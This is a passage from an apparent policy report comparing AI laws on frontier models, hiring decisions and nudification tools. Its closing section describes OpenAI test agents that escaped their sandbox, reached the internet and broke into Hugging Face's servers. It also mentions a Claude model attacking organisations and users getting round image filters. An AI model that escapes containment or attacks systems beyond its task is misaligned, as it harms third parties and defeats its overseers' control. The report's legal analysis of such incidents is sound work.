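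The revenue condition, however, only removes companies from the heavier tier. A company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if none of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would have covered that company because of its spending. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, is not a frontier model in California, although a developer-based law would cover a company like Meta.

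Requiring both conditions does address the concern in the California report about large industrial firms that are only experimenting with AI. Under SB 53, such a firm has no duties unless it trains a model on a scale beyond experimentation.

Revenue is a worse measure than research spending for companies that have not started selling anything. A start-up with billions in investment could train one of the strongest models and still be a smaller frontier developer, with no duty to publish a safety framework. It would join the higher tier only in the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure of research spending, it would probably qualify while the model was still in training.

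Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, urged legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones, and gave DeepSeek as their example. This is correct, but it supports their amendment less than it seems to, because the compute threshold would have excluded DeepSeek's V3 and R1 even if the revenue condition had been removed. Some of the groups' members also had a commercial interest in smaller competitors carrying the same burden. Anthropic, which the act covers, took the opposite view that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models.

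Any law that covers only developers above a certain revenue or level of research spending will miss some of the people who can do harm. The most obvious are small firms, which can increasingly afford to build capable models. Others are academic laboratories, whose protein and genome models the law would leave out even if it had no compute threshold.

People who modify open-weight models are the hardest group to cover. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards for a few thousand dollars has no duties under the act. SB 1047 would not have made that person a developer either, but it would have required the original developer to consider such changes before release. The business groups wanted SB 53 to say explicitly that a developer's obligations end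 once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. That is fair to the developer, which cannot supervise a stranger's copy, but it would leave nobody responsible for the modified model.

SB 53 covers none of the three example systems introduced at the start of this report, since even the large chatbot model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Newer chatbot models exceed that threshold, and the act was written mainly for those.

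### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still under debate. The act's original version was closer to SB 1047 in scope. It covered developers that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million and had spent over $100 million in total on computation for such models, but it exempted universities' academic research.

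That version also covered distilled models, those trained on a frontier model's output, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Legislators were right to address distillation but set the threshold far too high. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, the additional training for DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model would have cost around $10,000.

The original penalties were much heavier than California's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee also noted that the bill had no process for revising its definitions.

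Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended act largely adopts California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold, and reduces the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act's main duties start on 1 January 2027. A company too small for California's heavier tier will generally be too small in New York as well, so the New York law mainly strengthens oversight of the same few companies rather than covering new ones.

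### The bills in Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three share a basic structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. So the proposals are aimed mainly at models and their developers, but they differ in how they treat company size and in which acts trigger their duties.

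The FRONTIER Act comes closest to California's approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Its requirements varied with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Franklin said it targeted a "handful of companies", which would have had to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor. Her version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

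Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators working inside AI companies test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before release. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them. Such a limit would apply to a company's research programme, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing its work among several models.

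SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability depends on what a model does, so it could in principle cover harms that testing missed. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The number of companies each proposal would cover depends on how the final text, or the new regulator, defines an advanced model. A power to block dangerous models is of little use against a small biological model that the definition leaves out. None of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws, so SB 53 could remain in force alongside a federal act. However, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that is consistent with the state law's purposes. The breadth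 of the federal definition could therefore influence whether California's legislature widens its own or leaves small developers out for longer.

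## Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado's legislators passed SB 24-205 with programs such as those that rank job applicants in mind. California's SB 53 does not cover small programs of this kind. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act on 17 May 2024, but it never took effect. In May 2026, weeks before its requirements were due to start, the state replaced it with a lighter law that still regulates decisions about people.

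### What made a system high-risk

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "consequential decisions". It defined these as decisions with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, a job, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. An AI system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one. Any AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome.

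This test depended mainly on what a customer did with a system, whereas the EU's Annex III depends on the purpose the provider states. If a supermarket chain had used a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot would have become high-risk regardless of its instructions. The supermarket would have carried most of the burden, because a developer had to guard only against risks from the uses it intended or had agreed to by contract.

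The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. Developers and deployers (the businesses using the systems) had to take reasonable care to prevent it. A developer also had to describe to its customers the system's training data, known limits and testing for discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. It also had to tell people about the system before the decision. Anyone it turned down could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, to a human where technically feasible.

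Businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the yearly assessment if they used the system as intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on any suitable assessment the developer had given them. They still had to take reasonable care and notify applicants. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act.

### The excluded technologies

The act excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks and some that only detect patterns in past decisions. It then listed 18 technologies that were not high-risk:

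- anti-fraud tools without facial recognition, anti-malware, anti-virus, cybersecurity, firewalls, and spam and robocall filters
- networking, domain registration, website loading, web caching and web hosting
- calculators, databases, data storage, spell-checkers and spreadsheets
- video games that use AI
- conversational systems that give information, make recommendations and answer questions, if their use policy prohibits discriminatory or harmful content

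Every technology on the list lost the exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Since that was already the test for a high-risk system, the list changed almost nothing. A bank that used a chatbot to turn down loan applicants, for example, would still have been covered by the act. The list probably served to reassure software companies.

The gap therefore comes from the 2024 act's focus on decisions, not from its carve-out for conversational systems. A chatbot can give a teenager dangerous medical advice, or help someone make a pathogen, without deciding whether anybody gets a job or a loan. The act required only that users of such a chatbot be able to tell they were dealing with AI. Colorado dealt with chatbots in a separate 2026 act, HB 26-1263. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have asked the state to write stronger rules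 for that act.

### A hiring screener under two kinds of law

The CV-screening tool would have been high-risk in Colorado once an employer used it to rank applicants. SB 53 does not cover it because its vendor used far too little compute and because a tool trained for one task is not a foundation model.

Frontier laws leave out small decision systems partly because the systems are small, but also because the laws address different harms. If the vendor rebuilt the tool on a frontier model, the model's developer would have duties under SB 53 but the vendor would not, and the developer's risk assessments would cover catastrophes, not unfair rankings of applicants. Lowering a frontier law's threshold would therefore do little for job applicants. This matters mainly in states where a frontier law is the only AI law.

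The best-known lawsuit over a hiring tool is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

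Workday did not make the hiring decisions itself, so the case also tests whether a vendor can be liable for them. In July 2024 the federal court in California let the suit go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The suit also includes claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday argued that California's civil-rights laws did not apply, an argument the judge called "odd" for a company based in the state (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), without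 deciding whether the software had discriminated.

Mobley is relying on anti-discrimination law, which regulates conduct. He has difficulty getting evidence because an applicant sees the rejection but not the ranking behind it. Colorado's 2024 act would have helped by requiring an employer using such a tool to tell applicants about it in advance and to explain to rejected applicants how the tool contributed to the decision and what data it used. The act gave applicants no right to sue, but it left their rights under other laws intact.

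### New York City's hiring law in practice

Colorado's act produced no evidence about how such duties work, but New York City has had a narrower law in force since July 2023. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must commission an independent audit of the tool every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above average. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though the city's law sets no minimum.

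*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit, which is a similar share. The rate among all employers may be lower, because the sample deliberately included companies whose audits the researchers had already found. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

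For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer and found 116 audits published by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those 500 companies used software to track applicants. This comparison overstates the shortfall because some of that software only stores applications and would not need an audit.

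The city's rules explain much of the lack of published audits. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer interviews every applicant and gives the interview and the tool's score equal weight, it does not have to have the tool audited, even though the score can easily decide who gets the job. It would need an audit if it gave the score 51% of the weight. Only the employer knows the weights, and if it concludes that the law does not apply, it publishes nothing that anyone could check. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

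When an employer has published no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it uses no automated decision tool, uses one the rules don't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* went too far when it described widespread noncompliance, because missing audits alone do not prove that.

Employers also have a reason to read the rules narrowly. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and an audit with bad results could be used as evidence in one. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail to meet that threshold. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then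 decided not to publish it. The published results therefore probably make the tools in use look better than they are.

Weak enforcement added to the problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

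More careful reviewers could have caught the 17 problems without any change to the law. Employers that publish nothing would have been harder to catch, since the law gives the agency no power to search for unreported tools. Colorado's 2024 wording would have narrowed this gap, because a score that counts for half of a decision can clearly alter the outcome. But a Colorado employer would still have been the first to judge whether its own system was covered, and an applicant who received no notice would have had little reason to complain. The EU's approach is better because it requires providers to register even the systems they consider exempt, which gives inspectors a record to check.

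### The replacement of May 2026

Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025 (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and the legislature only postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026. xAI then asked a federal court to block the act. The attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the request, and on 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act.

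The table compares the two, using Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) for the new act.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system in the decision | Substantial factor | Material influence |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Developer must document the system for customers | Yes | Yes |
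| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Time to correct a violation before enforcement | None guaranteed | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The CV-screening tool is still covered. The new act counts a system as a material influence if its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. The employer must still warn applicants and explain rejections, but neither it nor the vendor has to check whether the tool discriminates. Anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new act divides liability for discrimination between vendor and employer according to fault and voids contract terms that would shift that liability from one to the other.

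Some of the new exclusions have more effect than the old list did. One excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review. A program that condenses a long application into three lines could leave out the qualification that would have won the applicant an interview, and the employer could still say that it only summarised. This invites the same self-serving judgements as New York's rule. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 address the problem by presuming material influence in some circumstances. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for a narrower presumption.

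As of 20 November, the new act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Enforcement could start later because the court order in the xAI case also covers replacement legislation.

### Cost, vagueness, lobbying or the choice of object

The 2024 act did not fail mainly because it regulated consequential decisions. Legislators had two years to reconsider that choice, and they kept it while removing the most expensive duties. California had done much the same with its frontier bill, reducing the duties but still regulating frontier models.

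Polis and the industry both objected to the cost of complying. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime", and technology companies warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). No business ever had to carry out an impact assessment under the act, so the actual cost is unknown. The objection is plausible for a mid-sized employer that buys a hiring tool and knows little about how it works, but less so for the tool's vendor, which ought to test for discrimination anyway.

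Vagueness also mattered, though probably less. Almost anything, including a search result, might count as a factor that "assists" in a decision and could alter it. In December 2024, the software industry group BSA proposed tying the definition of a high-risk system to its intended purpose, which would have moved the act closer to the EU's approach (BSA, 2024). The legislature instead chose "materially influence", which is somewhat narrower but still imprecise, and let the attorney general define it further. That would be a poor solution if vagueness had been the decisive problem.

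The influence of lobbying is hard to separate from that of cost, because the lobbyists talked about cost. The timing still suggests that outside pressure was decisive. The 2025 amendments failed even though the objections were already familiar. The replacement passed by an overwhelming majority after xAI had sued and the Trump administration had issued an executive order against state AI laws, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes as a further complication. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites the EU's decision to delay its own high-risk rules as a sign of the same mood.

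Regulating decisions rather than models indirectly added to the opposition to Colorado's law. California's SB 53 places its heavier duties on a handful of rich AI companies, while Colorado's law applies to employers, lenders, hospitals and landlords across the state. Each extra duty therefore burdens far more people and creates far more opponents. Colorado could have reduced that opposition at the start by requiring vendors to do the testing and leaving ordinary employers responsible only for notices and appeals. The 2026 act reduced employers' duties, but it also removed vendors' duty to prevent discrimination.

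## Tools that make sexual images of real people, and the EU ban of 2026

A nudification tool is an app or website that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic fake nude. Colorado's law on decisions does not apply to such a tool because it is not used to make decisions about jobs or loans. The frontier laws of California and New York do not apply because the tool can run on a small image model. The EU's AI Act did not prohibit these tools until 2 December 2026.

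### Why the original Act missed these tools

The 2024 Act banned eight practices, but not making sexual images of people without their consent. Annex III did not list this use either, so these tools were not high-risk. They fell only under the transparency tier. The provider of an image generator had to mark its output as artificial, and a business that used AI to make a deepfake had to disclose that, as Mayer Brown explains. These duties began only in August 2026, and providers with older tools had until December to add the marks.

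An AI label helps when the harm comes from deception, as with a forged speech by a politician, but a fake nude humiliates the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, calls transparency, or removal after the harm is done, "not nearly enough".

Making such images is a specific use, so legislators could have closed this gap within a use-based law by adding one clause to the banned practices. They had reason to consider it. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that the apps had been spreading and causing scandals for years, and one of those scandals, over fake images of girls in Spain, happened in 2023 while the Act was still being negotiated.

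The Act's rules for models would not have filled the gap. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022, is among the most widely used open image models. Its model card reports 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. At the rated speed of 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, that gives:

(150,000 ÷ 168) × 1.9 × 10^20 = 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Training runs usually achieve a third to a half of the hardware's rated speed, so the total was probably between 5 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models and less than a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Adapting the finished model to produce a particular kind of picture takes very little additional compute.

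Newer image models are larger, and some probably exceed 10^23 FLOP. But the developer of an ordinary open-source model above that threshold would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, neither of which protects the people in the pictures. A lower threshold would therefore have covered more image models without addressing the harm.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

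The best-known episode involved Grok, a general chatbot from a rich company, xAI. On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked it to undress or sexualise women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks on 14 January. The separate Grok app reportedly still altered photographs this way after X's restrictions (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

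The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The center judged 12,995, or 65%, to be sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million sexualised images (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

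The two estimates are closer than they look because the Center's total includes men and children and covers a slightly longer period. Its figure for women alone was almost two million. The Center also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. That number is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction.

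Neither total counts only images made without consent, because the Center did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. "Sexualised" also covers more than nudity, since many users asked for swimwear or suggestive poses.

Regulators mostly turned to laws on platforms and personal data. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened one under the Online Safety Act, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission followed in February under EU privacy law. These laws suited the case because Grok was built into X, a huge platform. The special duties for very large platforms would not apply to a small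 website that only makes fake nudes.

The AI Act offered much less. xAI had trained its leading language models with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so it had to assess and reduce their systemic risks, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until August. Even then, a general duty to manage risk works more slowly and less certainly than a ban on a particular kind of output.

### The new prohibition

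The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not ban tools that make sexual images of real people. The Council introduced a ban in its negotiating position of March 2026, and Parliament added an equivalent at about the same time, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final version covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexual activity, if the person has not explicitly consented. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

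The ban applies in three situations:

- A provider puts a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material.
- A provider puts a system on the market that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A deployer uses any system for this purpose.

Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

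The EU ban is narrower than the public debate about Grok might suggest. It excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, cartoonish depictions, and edits that do not make an existing image more explicit. It would therefore not cover many of the swimwear pictures on X, and the published totals do not show how many of Grok's images it would have covered.

The ban on use also has a large exception, because the AI Act does not impose a deployer's duties on people acting in a purely personal capacity. It therefore probably does not reach most individuals who make a fake nude of a classmate or former partner, and those cases are left to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize creating and publicly sharing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

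*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, accepts that the harms are real but criticises legislators for rushing the new bans and bypassing the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. The criticism is partly justified, because companies had to comply before they had final advice. The Commission published draft guidelines only as the bans took effect, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027. But waiting for the ordinary review would have kept the tools lawful for longer, and banning them would still have required new legislation.

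### Missing safeguards as the trigger

The second part of the ban departs from the Act's usual reliance on a provider's stated purpose. If a system readily makes the prohibited images and the provider has done too little to stop it, the provider's description of the product is no defence. This applies both to a chatbot company that truthfully describes its product as an assistant for everyday tasks and to a nudification site that claims to serve only adults who want altered pictures of themselves.

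The rule also applies regardless of size, to a one-person website running a small model as well as to a chatbot that took 10^26 operations to train. Koever explains that for a general chatbot, the ban covers only the part of the system that generates the prohibited content.

A prohibition in the terms of service is therefore not enough by itself. Consistently excluding high-risk uses in documents and marketing may keep a chatbot out of the high-risk tier, but the ban requires the company to change what the product does. The European Union's examples include removing unsuitable training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. A provider of a tool made for sexual images must also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

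This flexibility creates uncertainty for developers, who can calculate their training compute in advance but can't know whether a court will find their safeguards "reasonable and adequate". The preamble requires measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. Safeguards could meet one of these conditions but not the other. For example, OpenAI and Google block requests for such images, but Koever notes that users can get around the blocks. The law does not demand perfect safeguards, but once a provider learns of a workaround, it has to take reasonable steps to fix it.

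This kind of trigger suits a harm that regulators can describe precisely and test for. It would be harder to use for a vague danger such as manipulation, because nobody could specify which outputs the safeguards should stop. It also shifts work from classifying technology to examining products, which is awkward for tools of this kind.

### The first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) says that only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Both accounts draw on the same investigation by the news outlet Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, so they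 do not independently confirm each other.

The sites mainly relied on asking users to confirm, by ticking a box or dismissing a warning, that they had consent. To avoid using a real person's photograph, the investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated portrait to ten sites. No site rejected the portrait for its content, and six produced a nude result without payment.

That test is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the portrait did not exist. A volunteer's photograph would raise a similar problem, since the volunteer would have consented. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or creating a legally protected way to test the sites with donated pictures. A volunteer test would still be useful under the second part of the ban. If a stranger can upload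 the volunteer's picture and get a result by ticking a box, the site has no reliable way to establish consent, and the regulator can show this without finding an actual victim.

Enforcement also depends on having a regulator. National authorities share the work with the Commission's AI Office, which handles AI built into very large platforms and so would supervise Grok on X. Germany has given the task to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban began, according to a statement by its Green party (Grüne (2026)). A first-day count cannot show that the ban has failed, but the lack of an authority is a failure that would have occurred whether the law regulated uses or models.

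The Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. These requests may produce results faster than pursuing each site, because the sites need customers and suppliers. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

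### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, targets the publication of intimate images rather than the tools that make them. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic computer-made ones. Platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, which began in May 2026, four months after the Grok episode.

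| Situation | EU ban | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| A site sells fake nudes made without consent | Prohibited | Does not ban the tool |
| A general chatbot makes them for lack of safeguards | Prohibited | Does not ban the tool |
| A private person posts one | Probably outside the ban; other laws may apply | A crime |
| A social network hosts one | Outside the ban; the Digital Services Act applies | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
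| Someone makes one at home and shows nobody | Probably outside the ban | Not covered |

The American law has the advantage of applying regardless of the technology used. It covers genuine photographs, pictures from commercial apps and pictures from downloaded models in the same way, and no developer can escape it by using less compute or describing its product differently. Its weakness is that the removal duty helps only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it, and a copy may already be on a platform the victim does not know about. The EU ban can apply earlier, to the supplier, but it does nothing about images already circulating.

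The two approaches complement each other, and the EU already has a version of both. A company that operates on both sides of the Atlantic has to comply with each law separately, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions.

### Models that people have already downloaded

Open image models are the hardest case for either law. At least two of the sites in the December investigation sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The EU ban applies to the site's operator, regardless of who trained the model. It may also apply to the developer, depending on how easily the released version makes the prohibited images and what safeguards came with it.

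AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others, which it thought would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Koever reports that the new rules take account of this concern by making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as a separate system. This test is much better than the Commission's one-third rule for modified general-purpose models, because removing safeguards would almost never trigger that rule.

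The ban may also influence what developers release next. Leaving nude images out of the training data limits the model itself until someone retrains it, whereas people who download a model can leave out a separate filter. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but users could keep the earlier version.

The EU ban still applies to people who already have such a model if they offer it to others as a service, and the American act applies if they publish what it makes. A public site needs hosting, advertising and a way to take payments, so regulators can approach the companies that provide them. A person who runs the model on a home computer needs none of these, and the authorities may learn about that person only when a victim discovers the image.

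## Models used only inside a company: the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal deployment, where a company uses a model in its own operations without releasing it.

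### The tests and the break-in

To measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to control their internet access. It switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products. On 8 July agents reached the internet anyway and began looking for solutions to the test. Although no person had told them to attack anyone, they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. A review by METR, an independent research institute, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

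Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests four days later and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI had seen earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, and staff who investigated an alert on 27 June decided the test did not have to stop.

Two models were involved: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. OpenAI gives the research model "the broadest confirmed role". Only a few employees had used it, all for internal research. GPT-5.6 is a commercial product, though the agents in the test ran with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

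Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, when a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Placing on the market

Under the AI Act, a developer places a general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Selling access through an online service and publishing the model's parameters both count.

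The Act also covers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. The clause that applies the Act to model developers mentions only placing models on the market. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, supports covering internal deployment but acknowledges that a company could rely on this difference in wording.

Three exclusions also help the company:

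- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

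The exclusion in Article 3(63) keeps an unreleased model out of the strict tier, much as the Commission's language test keeps out ESM3. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this exclusion fatal in this case and argues that legislators had a finished, static model in mind. The European Commission states in its questions and answers on the Act that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

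On a literal reading, the Act did not cover the research model in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points to the same gap: the duties to report serious incidents and to secure a model begin once the model is on the market, and this one never was. The duties therefore never begin for a model that its developer does not release.

Article 2(6) is less certain to help OpenAI. The company used the model only for research, but had trained it to be more persistent and better at working with other agents, qualities that are useful in a commercial product. The Act does not define scientific research, so a court would have to decide whether product research at an AI company qualifies.

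### The case for covering unreleased models

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Andrš is concerned about AI research as well as hacking. AI companies increasingly use their own models for this research, and a model that helps build its successor may have large effects even if it has no outside customers.

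The main textual support for covering such models is Recital 97, in the Act's preamble. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into the developer's own AI system and puts that system into service. Apollo Research argues that this can include a model inside an internal system, since a company can put a system into service for its own use. An agent combines a model with other software, so this reasoning could apply to the agents in OpenAI's test.

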